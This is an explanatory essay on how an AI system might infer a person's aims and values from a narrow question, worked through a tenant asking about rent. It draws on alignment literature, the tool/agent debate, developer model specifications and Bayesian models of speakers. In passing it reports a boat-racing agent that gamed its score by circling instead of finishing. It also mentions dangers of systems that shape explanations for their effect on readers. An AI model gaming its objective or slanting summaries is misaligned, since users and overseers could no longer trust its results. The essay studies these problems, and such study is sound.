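# Inferring what a person cares about from what they ask

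## What a question about effects leaves unsaid

People often ask an AI system what effect a decision will have, such as what a new drug will do to their blood pressure or what a second job will do to their tax bill. The system can give a correct figure and still leave them worse off, because most people care about more than the one quantity they asked about. To do better, the system has to infer what they care about from their question. How to do this is a long-standing problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and researchers in the field disagree about how hard it is.

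A tenant asks, "What will moving to Riverside do to my rent?" Her rent would fall by 200 a month, but her commuting costs would rise by 260, and she would spend an extra hour a day travelling, time that some tenants value at 300 a month. Telling her only that her rent would fall by 200 is accurate, but it may lead her to make a bad move.

| What the calculation includes | Monthly change if she moves |
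|---|---|
| Rent | 200 better |
| Rent and commuting costs | 60 worse |
| Rent, commuting costs and the extra hour, for a tenant who values it at 300 | 360 worse |

The short answer is accurate. It may even be the right one to give, since a tenant who has already worked out her commute needs only the rent figure and would find the rest tedious. But the wording of her question doesn't distinguish her from a tenant who has never thought about the commute.

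### Requests, aims and utility functions

The *request* is the words a person gives the system, in this case the question about rent. The *aim behind the request* is what she wants to achieve or decide with the answer. The tenant is probably deciding whether to move, but someone who has already signed the lease and is drawing up a budget could ask the same question. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, whether or not she has stated it. The tenant may well prefer her present flat to Riverside overall, even if she hasn't compared them yet.

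A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s when a person's choices under uncertainty fit such a rule. Their theorem is about lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability for each, and it needs four conditions:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good.
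- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.

A person who meets all four conditions ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by probability. Her utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. The theorem establishes that this function exists, but a tenant can satisfy every condition without anyone, herself included, ever having written hers down.

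Her utility function could be simple for a choice this small. Let *r* be the change in her monthly rent, *c* the change in her monthly commuting costs, *h* the extra hours of travel a day, and *v* what an hour a day is worth to her per month. The utility of moving, compared with staying, is then −*r* − *c* − *vh*. If *r* = −200, *c* = 260 and *h* = 1, this is −60 − *v*. She mentions *r* in her request, and the system can look up *c* and *h* if it knows where she works. It has no direct evidence about *v*. If she has another reason to live in Riverside, such as a sister next door, the formula is also missing a term.

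In *value learning*, a machine infers what people care about from evidence, instead of having programmers write it down by hand. Soares argues for this in *The Value Learning Problem* because a machine does what its programmers formally specified, which could be far from what they intended. Much of current practice already assumes that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives two examples. Inverse reinforcement learning works back from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it, and reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a system on people's judgements of its outputs.

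Eckersley disputes this assumption in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, arguing that utility functions run into practical and conceptual difficulty when a system must pursue several independent objectives that do not reduce to one another. Money and time can be two such objectives. A tenant with no settled rate of exchange between them fails the completeness condition, so there is no *v* to discover for her.

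### A wish and everything it leaves out

Stories about the damage done by taking a request literally are much older than computers. *AIs as Modern Genies* recalls Tithonus, who received immortality without youth, and the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetched water until it flooded the house. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) turned the genie story into an argument about how much information a wish has to contain.

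His example is an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine and keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. It has no mind and doesn't understand English. Its owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is inside. He scans her photograph and sets the device to favour futures in which her body is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, which meets that setting very well. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck, which also meets the setting because she is outside the building.

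The son could keep adding exclusions to his wish, but Yudkowsky thinks this is hopeless and concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The son wants his mother alive, unburned and untraumatised. He would also prefer that the family dog survive the rescue, though he would accept its death if necessary. Each exclusion records only one of the indefinitely many judgements he could make. He didn't think to mention these preferences when he made the wish, because a human rescuer would not have considered blowing up the building.

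Yudkowsky wrote in a May 2024 note that the essay was about the algorithmic complexity of human values (roughly, the length of their shortest complete description), which bears on what one would have to get a machine to value. He rejected the common reading of it as a claim that machines would fail to understand what humans want, and he did not mean that a superintelligence would be unable to predict human values. Similarly, a system may contain ample information about how people feel about long commutes and still return only the rent figure, if nothing in its design makes that information affect its choice of answer.

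The argument has less force when a system has few options to choose from. The tenant is choosing between two flats, and on these figures a system that misreads her can cost her at most 360 a month. It could avoid that mistake by considering two or three more quantities, without needing an entire human morality. But if it searches for the lowest rent among all the dwellings in the country, the result may be derelict or five hours from her job. The wider the set of options, the more likely it is that the one that scores best on the stated measure is terrible in some respect the measure omits. The Outcome Pump searches over every physically possible future, so in Yudkowsky's example a small omission is fatal.

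### Would an oracle warn the person who asks?

One natural precaution is to build a system that never acts. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes an *oracle* as an AI that only answers questions, and notes that people often propose it as a solution. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) discussed the most common form of this proposal, which is that a machine that only answers questions needs no goals and therefore no knowledge of human values.

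He replied that answering a question is itself a directed activity. The system has to choose how to work on the problem, what information to gather, and which of an enormous number of possible answers to give. People overlook this because answering questions feels effortless to them. A woman who glances at her watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything, yet her answer depends on a trained brain and a carefully engineered watch.

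Yudkowsky then pointed out that an AI that acted in the world with a full grasp of human values would manage the consequences of its own actions, whereas an oracle leaves that job to the person who asked. He asked whether the oracle would consider what follows from its answer, and care about it as the person would, enough "to warn you if anything of value is lost". If it does, its builders have already solved the problem they hoped to avoid, and Yudkowsky wondered why such a machine would need human questioners at all. If it does not, the tenant gets a true answer and finds out about the loss afterwards.

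He thinks telling the machine to answer questions the way people meant them works no better, because what a speaker meant "isn't a natural category". A programmer can point to a tenant's rent, which is a number in a contract, but can't point in the same way to what she meant by asking about it, which depends on her plans and on what she assumes her listener knows.

One could object that people give this sort of warning all the time without a theory of human value. A friend who heard the tenant's question would mention the commute. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that the friend has something better than a theory, a brain of the same kind as the tenant's. He says people predict one another by using their own minds as black boxes, without needing to understand how they work. The warning takes the friend almost no effort because evolution and a lifetime among other people have already supplied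 the necessary abilities. Both the objection and the answer seem right, and they leave open whether someone could build a machine that does what the friend does without first working out why it succeeds.

### Karnofsky's program, line by line

*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) made public a call and the six weeks of emails that followed it between Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had co-founded Skype and gave money to the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky thought people would most likely build a machine that only reports. Tallinn warned that ambiguity in a question put to a powerful oracle could be disastrous, and cited the essay on wishes. Karnofsky answered that the essay applied well to a machine that brings outcomes about, but not to one that only reports. He compared his machine to Google Maps,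 which suggests and draws a route and lets the user pick another road or correct the destination, but does not drive the car.

He first sketched the idea on 13 May in two lines of code. One computed a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, and the other was `print $prediction`. The code contained no utility function. The tenant's question is much like this, with moving to Riverside as the hypothetical action. But a full prediction of her life there would cover the bus timetable, the damp in the bathroom and thousands of other things besides the rent. If the program prints everything, she will have trouble finding the 260 for commuting. If it prints only the rent, she gets the misleading answer. Someone has to decide what to print, and the decision depends on what matters to her. Yudkowsky later told Karnofsky, more generally, that every action has a huge number of consequences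 and a person who had to hear them all would never finish.

On 18 May Karnofsky sent a fuller version, which recommends an action as well as predicting its results. Six of its lines contain the main points.

In the line `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input());`, the program builds a rule for scoring outcomes from what the user typed. Karnofsky described this as "just a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants". In the Riverside case, the input mentions only rent, but the rule has to include commuting costs and travel time, with a weight on time that differs from one tenant to the next. The program has to do nearly all of its inference about her values in this step.

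**`foreach $action in $all_possible_actions {`** The program goes through the options one at a time. Karnofsky took the set of options as given, but the options open to a person depend on her circumstances. She may have a lease she cannot break, or a landlord who would lower the rent if she asked. If "ask the landlord" is missing from the set, the program cannot recommend it, whatever scoring rule it uses. Yudkowsky objected in 2012 that real planners do not try every option. A route-finder uses rules of thumb to decide which routes to examine, and on harder problems the answer will depend partly on which options the search generates easily.

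**`$action_outcome = prediction_function($action,$data);`** The program predicts what would happen under each option. This step uses facts about the tenant, such as where she works and whether she owns a car, but mostly not her values. Her values still affect what the prediction needs to cover, because a utility function can only score what the predicted outcome describes. For example, a correct weight on travel time has no effect if the prediction leaves out travel time.

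**`$utility = utility_function($action_outcome);`** The program applies the rule from the opening line to the predicted outcome. No new knowledge of the person enters.

The line `if ($utility > $leading_utility)` makes the program keep whichever option has scored best so far, so misreading what the tenant cares about can lead it to recommend the wrong flat. If the scoring rule counts only rent, Riverside beats her present flat by 200. If it also counts commuting costs, Riverside loses by 60. The forecast is the same in both runs and contains no errors, so better forecasting would not have helped her.

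**`report($leading_action);`** Finally, the program presents the winning option. Karnofsky imagined an interface that would break the action into parts and show predictions for different times and assumptions. Choosing what to show raises the same difficulty as `print`, and again requires knowing what she would want to see and what she already knows.

Karnofsky then asked Tallinn which of these functions worried him, and Tallinn named `prediction_function`. He feared that such a powerful predictor would have side effects, or that somebody would use it to build something more dangerous. He later called the function a rug under which the design swept every potential problem. The rest of the correspondence is mostly about that function, and neither man came back to the program's opening line, which works out what the speaker wants.

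### The case for "human-quality" understanding

Karnofsky's position is stronger than the word "just" suggests, because it requires nothing beyond what people already do. A competent assistant who hears the question about Riverside can work out that the tenant is thinking of moving and that a move has other costs. In Karnofsky's design, only the predictor has to do more than humans and computers already could.

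*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces his later and better-known statement of the idea, which contrasts such a system, a "tool", with an "agent". Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter P on the existing data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person to use or ignore. Karnofsky granted that a tool might "misinterpret" a question and rank the wrong option first, but a user who dislikes the result can change the parameters and run it again. He saw no reason to expect the tool to display its results in a deliberately misleading way, since it pursues no aim of its own. He added that almost all existing software works this way, and rightly complained that *Dreams of Friendliness* had not dealt with the comparison.

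The tenant would have trouble finding out that the program had misread her. When Google Maps misunderstands a destination, the user can see the route running to the wrong town, but "It falls by 200" has no such visible flaw. If she has forgotten the commute, nothing in the answer will remind her of it. Running the program again helps people who already suspect what is missing, and they hardly need the correction. Oddly, the 2012 statement also gives no step for choosing P, although in the emails a function had to build the scoring rule from the user's words. For the tenant, the choice of P determines whether Riverside comes first or last.

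### Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky called four components of the program "magical", by which he meant, without disparagement, that nobody had yet said how they work. These were the grasp of the user's utility function, the model of the world, the search for plans, and the step that explains the plan to the user. The tenant's values enter at two of the four. Yudkowsky complained that people had begun to argue about safety as though someone had already written these functions, when the pseudocode only named them.

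When a chess program recommends a pawn move and its owner asks why, the accurate answer is a search tree with billions of branches. When a planner predicts that a certain stretch of DNA codes for a protein that cures cancer, no human can check unaided that the protein will fold as predicted. The natural fix is to require understandable plans, which means somebody has to define "understandable". A system that scores explanations by their effect on the reader also brings new dangers.

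Stuart Armstrong made the same point in *Tools versus agents* (2012), in the week after Karnofsky's critique appeared. He accepted that a list of bad plans would be useful, because its readers could see what the machine had got wrong about their wishes and adjust it. But a capable planner's best plan will read more like "fund that laboratory, send this email to that politician" than "cure all diseases", so people will have to judge it from a summary. A good summary must be accurate and leave out irrelevant detail, and deciding what is irrelevant requires a view of what the reader cares about. Armstrong concluded that "the summary ability is nearly the entirety of the problem".

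He also argued that people cannot simply choose the best of several summaries, because they do not know what is being summarized. The tenant has the same problem on a small scale. "Your rent falls by 200" and "your monthly costs rise by 60" both describe the move to Riverside correctly, but she can tell which serves her better only if she already knows about the commute.

Karnofsky was not persuaded. He replied that ordinary software handles this all the time. Google Maps does not reason as he does, yet its designers found a way to present its conclusions so that he can use them. Yudkowsky thought the comparison proved little, since a route-finder is far simpler than a human brain. He pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and whose individual predictions could hardly have been explained. For a rent question, Karnofsky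 has the stronger argument, because rent, fares and minutes are easy to display once the system has picked them out. But picking them out is the hard part, and a good interface does not do that by itself.

Karnofsky later changed his mind about a related question. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published on Open Philanthropy's website, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had once assumed relevant experts had strong reasons not to worry about the alignment of AI with human values, and had thought the difference between tools and agents was a good candidate for such a reason. Getting to know the field changed his view of the experts. This does not amount to conceding that the function for understanding the speaker was harder to write than he had supposed.

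The two men disagreed less about that function than the tone of their dispute suggests. Yudkowsky did not think it impossible, since he wrote in the same 2012 reply that the complexity of wishes is hidden but neither infinite nor unlearnable. Karnofsky never claimed to know how to write it. Whether language models have since supplied it is a separate dispute. Neither man examined the standard of "human-quality", which covers a wide range of listeners. A letting agent who hears the question about Riverside may well say "it falls by 200" and move on to the contract, while a friend would bring up the commute. Even the friend could not say whether the extra hour is worth 300 a month to the tenant or nothing.

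## Decide what to infer: the instruction, the aim or the person's interest

The letting agent who says "it falls by 200" and the friend who brings up the commute may understand the tenant equally well but differ over what they owe her. The agent answers her question, while the friend tries to help with the decision behind it. Her mother might go further and tell her to stay put because long commutes wear people out. Anyone building a system to infer what the tenant cares about has to choose first between her instruction, her aim and her interest, since evidence that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

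### Gabriel's six targets

Researchers variously describe the goal of alignment as matching what we really desire, human values or the user's intentions. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that these are different goals. He distinguishes six things an AI system could align with, mostly for the simple case of one person and one machine. The tenant's answers below are illustrations that don't come from his paper.

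| Target | The system does | A possible answer about Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | "Your rent falls by 200." |
| Expressed intentions | what she means it to do | "You save 200 on rent but pay 260 more to get to work." |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | "Judging by how you travel now, you'd be 60 to 160 worse off." |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | "Once you'd tried the journey, you wouldn't want this." |
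| Interest or well-being | what is objectively best for her | "Stay where you are. You need the sleep." |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | "You'd lose 60 a month, and your flatmate can't cover the rent alone." |

If a tenant has forgotten the commute, an answer that only follows her instruction is too literal. Gabriel's examples of literalism are King Midas and an agent that, when trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. But the literal answer is the only one of the three that she can check against the listing.

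Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on the gap between instructions and intentions, though closing it may take a full model of human language and of the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. But an intention can rest on a mistake. If the tenant is convinced that rent alone decides whether a move saves money, and intends to find out only about rent, a system that read her intention perfectly would still return 200.

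Her behaviour might correct for this. Say she takes a bus to work that is half an hour a day slower than the train but saves her 50 a month. If she values her time at a steady rate, an extra hour a day costs her at most 100 a month, so moving would leave her between 60 and 160 worse off, rather than 360. That inference assumes she knows about the train and could afford it. Gabriel adds that choices reveal little about situations people rarely meet, and that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. People also prefer things that harm them, and their preferences adapt to hardship. A tenant who has always had long journeys may have stopped expecting anything better. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar complaint about current systems, which often give people what their clicks suggest they want, even though a person can click on a link without benefiting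 from it.

The obvious fix is to ask what she would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well. That removes the mistake about the train, but somebody now has to decide which facts the better-informed tenant knows, and whether she tried the journey in June or in January. She can't check the result either, because the informed version of her doesn't exist. A reading can be too free in this sense. Gabriel's own worry is that someone who is informed and reasons well could still have any goal, including self-harm. Some philosophers reply that a rational person would also choose worthwhile goals, and would not devote a life to counting blades of grass. Gabriel finds that idea of rationality too contested to rely on.

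Interests look like a firmer guide. People disagree about what makes a life go well, but most would include health, shelter, relationships and some control over one's own affairs. Acting on the tenant's interests risks paternalism, though, because she may know that she will be tired and still want to live next door to her sister. Gabriel objects instead that something can be in a person's interest without being permissible. Overstating her income on the application form might benefit the tenant, and a system that served only her interests would have no reason not to help her do it.

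Gabriel therefore turns to values, which he understands as principles that can combine the other targets. One of his examples is Mill's harm principle, which lets people do as they wish unless they would harm someone else. A system built on it would follow the tenant's direction about her own life but refuse to help her deceive the landlord. Gabriel admits that this leaves open which principles to use and who chooses them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) also objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes a narrower one in which values are the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Most people want low rent as a means to something else, but the tenant may value being home when her daughter gets back from school for its own sake, and she could name past choices in which it mattered.

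I would not have a rent calculator settle the foundations of ethics before it answers her, and Gabriel's later work suggests why it needn't.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) repeats that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed or unethical, but accepts that a system able to follow them may be a step towards one that follows shared principles.

### How a need turns into a question

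Librarians faced the tenant's problem long before AI researchers did. *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), by the information scientist Robert S. Taylor, uses interviews with librarians to describe four levels a need passes through before it reaches the reference desk.

1. The *visceral* need is real but unexpressed, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction. The tenant feels uneasy every time she looks at her bank balance.
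2. The *conscious* need is a description in her own mind, still rambling and ambiguous. She wonders whether she ought to live somewhere cheaper.
3. The *formalised* need is a clear statement of what she wants to know: would living in Riverside leave her better off, given where she works?
4. The *compromised* need is the question she actually puts, after adjusting it to what she thinks the library can supply. She asks what moving to Riverside will do to her rent.

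Taylor treated these levels as a continuum. He thought a good librarian works back from the compromised question to the formalised need, and sometimes to the conscious need.

His account explains why a sensible person would ask such a narrow question. The tenant may have thought about the commute but left it out because she thinks the system is a database of rents. If so, the omission is evidence of what she believes about the system, but only weak evidence of what she cares about. Taylor's levels also raise a problem for Gabriel's list, because at the visceral level she has no intention to infer, only an unease that could become a question about rent, her salary or whether to stay in the city.

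### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two large AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should interpret requests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (21 January 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude. It lists five things Claude should attend to in a request: immediate desires, final goals, background desiderata (standards the person would take for granted), autonomy and wellbeing.

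Claude should interpret immediate desires "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument rewritten. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably has the final goal of a working program, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, in the Riverside example it should mention the commute to the tenant and leave the decision to her. Anthropic also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

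OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. It wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions and values. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of the Spec's examples, in which a person is comparing job offers. The model may use a priority the person has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption clear and lets the person correct it. It may not slant an answer toward what it guesses the person would like to hear.

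The earlier wording put more emphasis on obedience. In a version that OpenAI quoted when it released a set of tests for the Spec, the assistant "must strive to follow all applicable instructions" unless a higher authority had overruled them. But the change may be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and give no guidance on difficult cases. The job-offer example is open to that complaint because the person has already named the priority. The tenant's case is harder because she has never mentioned her time.

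The companies differ more over Gabriel's last target. Anthropic ranks being ethical above being helpful, but wants Claude to weigh the two together rather than apply the ranking mechanically. Before the October revision, OpenAI described benefiting humanity as "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously", because the company would otherwise be judging moral questions for everyone. This difference hardly matters for a question about rent, since both documents support mentioning the commute. Neither gives a rule for how much weight her wellbeing should have against her wishes. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described.

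### Armstrong's constructed utility function

A utility function would supply those weights. For the tenant, finding *v* (the monthly value of an hour a day) and any missing terms would leave only arithmetic. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong published a research agenda for building such a function from what goes on in a person's head. He put the chance that this route would lead to safe AI at a little over 10 per cent.

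Armstrong starts with *partial preferences*, which exist inside a person's own mental model and compare situations that differ in one respect, such as "I'd rather be home by six than by seven." He looks inside the mental model because behaviour alone cannot establish what someone prefers. The system would ask short hypothetical questions, chosen to disturb the person's thinking as little as possible, and weight each partial preference by its intensity. It would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations, put them on a common scale and add them up. *Meta-preferences*, which are people's preferences about their own preferences, would raise or lower the weights.

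Suppose the tenant's sister does live in Riverside, and living next door to her is worth 200 a month to the tenant. With the extra hour at 300, moving scores −60 − 300 + 200 = −160, so she should stay. But she also wishes she were less impatient about travelling. If that wish cuts the weight on the hour to 100, the total becomes +40 and she should move. The decision therefore depends on how much the wish ought to count, which nobody could look up.

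Armstrong accepts this. He says his procedure constructs the utility function rather than discovering it, and he thinks it would be dangerous to assume otherwise, since theories that posit a true function offer no effective way to find it. He hopes the many arbitrary choices won't matter much, because any reasonable version would avoid disasters. He may be right about disasters, but the tenant's decision depends on a difference of 200 a month, and at that scale the arbitrary choices determine the advice.

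Armstrong insists on a utility function for practical reasons. Utility functions tend to stay stable when a system modifies itself, and they are easier to transfer between systems than other goal structures. His method also handles factual mistakes well. If the tenant wants to move only because she mistakenly thinks it will save money, the method keeps her wish for money and drops her wish to move. It does not improve anyone's character, so a selfish person would get a selfish utility function.

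*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that the plan has too many parts designed by hand. Researchers once tried to build image recognition from human-designed features and formal reasoning, but larger models with more computing power and almost none of those features were what eventually worked. The post is especially doubtful about meta-preferences, because people often endorse principles that would be disastrous if a machine applied them. A commenter replied that learning values is ordinary generalisation, and that a system could find the cases on which plausible readings disagree and ask people about those. The post's author answered that people are unreliable about unfamiliar cases, which matter most for a very powerful system. The commenter's argument seems stronger for the tenant, since she has commuted before and can say what she thinks of it.

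Armstrong conceded in another exchange that the methods that recognise cats in pictures might also learn how people model one another, given the right data, but he maintained that preferences would still be underdefined. He also noted an awkward problem with his own proposal: when a machine tells people what they really prefer, they will almost inevitably answer "no!"

### Norms for a good assistant

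In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the foundation of alignment, arguing that people construct them from reasons and values. The tenant may dislike long commutes because she wants to be home for her daughter. When the daughter leaves for university, that preference may vanish while the value behind it remains. Preferences also depend on other people and on social norms, and some are incomplete.

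They do not want to ban utility functions. In narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a journey, people willingly trade time against comfort, and a single score works well enough. A system that picks the tenant's bus could therefore use *v*. But where she lives affects far more of her life, and a score learned from her bus journeys may not work for choosing her home.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards appropriate to its role. By these standards, a good assistant does not assume it knows a person's preferences for certain. When a choice is hard, it helps the person choose without pretending to know which option is better. It respects other people, as well as any values of hers that may matter more than her immediate request. They argue that current training already works somewhat like this. The people who rate a model's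 answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, rather than what they would want for themselves, so their ratings are evidence about a standard.

The technical alternatives they list include utilities that take a range of values, which suit the tenant's case. If the system knows only that *v* lies between 0 and 300, moving without the sister leaves the tenant between 60 and 360 worse off. Staying is better for every value in that range, so the system can advise her without learning *v*. Adding 200 for the sister means that moving could leave her anywhere from 160 worse off to 140 better off. A good assistant would then tell her that the choice depends on whether the hour is worth more than 140 a month to her.

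One objection is that the proposal reintroduces preferences, because an assistant cannot respect what the tenant wants without finding out what it is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that the assistant must still learn each user's preferences, but they separate this from learning how to help in light of them. The distinction holds up, though inference remains about as hard as before. One could also fairly ask whether "a good assistant" is any clearer than Gabriel's "values", which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise as hard to put into practice. They answer that developers can train models on people's judgements of good assistance, as some already do.

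A harder question is who defines the role. A letting agency could decide that its assistant answers only questions about rent, and 200 would then be a perfect reply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the system, including tenants, to negotiate its standards. That is a good answer in principle, but tenants are seldom included in such negotiations.

Some of the disagreement with Armstrong arises because each side has different systems in mind. He wants a definition of human preferences that would still hold in a world where AI determines most of the future, and stability matters a great deal in that world. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect many systems with limited roles. An assistant that advises on flats is much closer to the systems they expect, and it can do its job without anyone's complete utility function.

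### Choosing by stakes and role

As a rule of thumb, the system should look further beyond the words of a request when the stakes are higher, and act on what it infers only as far as its role allows.

| Role | Little at stake, or easy to undo | Much at stake, or hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up facts | Answer the question as people ordinarily mean it | Answer it and name the main thing the figure leaves out |
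| Advises | Serve the aim behind the question | Serve the aim, and mention any threat to her interests she may have missed |
| Acts for her | Carry out her expressed intention | Put the trade-off to her and wait for her decision |

Looking beyond the tenant's request does little harm when it only adds a sentence she can ignore. If she has already worked out her commute, she loses a few seconds, and if she hasn't, she may avoid a year's lease she would regret. Acting on a guess about her interests is much riskier, so a system that can sign the lease should consider more than a lookup tool does, while assuming less about what is good for her. In every row, harm to other people limits what the system will do for her, so it should not invent an income for the application form, whatever the stakes.

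The rule works worst when one party defines Claude's role and another is affected by the result. Anthropic thinks that if an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, Claude should assume there is a plausible business reason and comply, but tell customers who bring up the weather that it can't discuss it. If a letting agency gave the same instruction about commuting, a tenant who asked about her commute would at least learn that she had to look elsewhere, but one who asked only about her rent would hear nothing about commuting.

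## Work out why someone would ask that question

A system that tries to serve the tenant's aim has to infer it from one sentence about rent. Philosophers, linguists and programmers have mostly worked backwards from such a question to a purpose that would make it sensible to ask.

### The clerk who adds the gate number

The usual starting point is the *cooperative principle*, which the philosopher of language Paul Grice presented in lectures in 1967. It holds that people in a conversation contribute what its shared purpose requires at that point. They give enough information but not too much, say what they have reason to believe, keep to what is relevant and try to be clear. Listeners expect this, so they can infer more than a speaker says. In Grice's example, a man beside a stationary car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by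 would be unhelpful if he thought the garage was shut, so the driver can assume it is open.

The same expectation explains how a true answer about rent can mislead. If the tenant assumes the system is cooperating with her, she can reasonably take "It falls by 200" to mean that the system has no other relevant information.

In 1980 James Allen and Raymond Perrault published a program that reasoned in this way about the questions people put to a clerk at a railway station. When a traveller asks when the Montreal train leaves, the clerk tells her the time and also the gate, which she didn't ask for. The program treats her question as one step in a plan. She may want the departure time so that she can be at the train when it leaves, and she may want to be there so that she can board it. The program also reasons from the two things people at a station usually want, to board a train or to meet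 one. It scores the partial plans by rules of thumb, marking down those that make little sense, and develops the most promising until one stands out. Then it looks for steps the traveller can't complete without help. She can't board a train without knowing where it is, so the program adds the gate to its answer.

This is close to what the tenant's friend does. If the tenant plans to save money by moving, not knowing the cost of the commute is an obstacle, and a helpful answer removes it. But Allen and Perrault could list both of the traveller's likely aims in advance. A question about rent fits many more plans, and a few scoring rules give little idea of how confident to be in any of them.

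### Three aims and their probabilities

Bayes' theorem gives the inference a more exact form:

P(aim | request) ∝ P(request | aim) × P(aim)

P(aim) is the *prior*, the probability of an aim before the person makes her request, and P(aim | request) is the *posterior*, its probability after. P(request | aim) comes from a *speaker model*, an assumption about how likely a person with a given aim is to make a given request. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results so that they add up to 1.

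Suppose the tenant cares about rent alone (perhaps because she needs the figure for a budget), her total outgoings, or money and time together. The priors in this table are illustrative, as are the chances that she would ask the question given each aim.

| Aim | Prior | Chance of asking about rent | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent alone | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Total outgoings | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
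| Money and time | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.29, and dividing each by 0.29 gives the last column. Her question nearly triples the probability that she cares about rent alone, since people with that aim are most likely to ask it. Total outgoings remains the best guess because many more tenants have that aim to begin with. The third row is more worrying, because a tenant who cares about her time loses most by moving, and the system now gives that aim only a third of its earlier probability.

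A budgeting service whose users have mostly signed their leases already might use priors of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. The same question then gives posteriors of 0.77, 0.20 and 0.03. The best reading is now that she wants only the rent figure, though the words and the speaker model haven't changed. With these chances of asking, rent alone is more probable than total outgoings whenever its prior is more than three-eighths of the other's. The prior can therefore decide the reading, and it has to come from knowledge of tenants in general or of this one.

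### How carefully do people choose a question?

The chances of asking also have to come from somewhere. A common choice is a *softmax* rule, under which people usually pick the request that serves them best but sometimes pick a worse one:

P(request | aim) ∝ exp(α × U(request, aim))

Here U is how useful the request is for that aim, minus the effort of making it, and α measures how consistently people choose the better option. They pick at random when α = 0 and almost always pick the best option when α is large.

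The *Rational Speech Act* framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, builds a theory of interpretation on this rule. Suppose a table holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker who wants one of them says "blue". The word fits two objects equally well, but a speaker who wanted the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one. If speakers favour words in proportion to how well they pick out the object (the softmax rule with α = 1), someone who wants the circle says "blue" a third of the time, and someone who wants the blue square says it half the time. A listener who started with no preference between the two should now assign a probability of 0.6 to the square and 0.4 to the circle.

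Questions need a different measure of usefulness, because a question gives its listener no direct information about the world. *Why do you ask?* (Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2015) measures it by what the asker can expect to learn. In the paper's model, she is more likely to ask a question if she expects to gain more information relevant to her goal, after subtracting the effort of asking. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, applied to her beliefs before and after the answer. The person answering then uses Bayes' theorem to infer her likely goals from the question, and favours answers that do well on average across them.

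The value of α can matter to the tenant as much as the prior does. Suppose she chooses between asking about rent and asking one broader question, and the chances in the table correspond to α = 1. Setting α to 0 makes both questions equally likely whatever her aim, so her choice reveals nothing and the posterior equals the prior. The first set of priors then gives these results at higher values:

| α | Rent alone | Total outgoings | Money and time |
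|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.00 |

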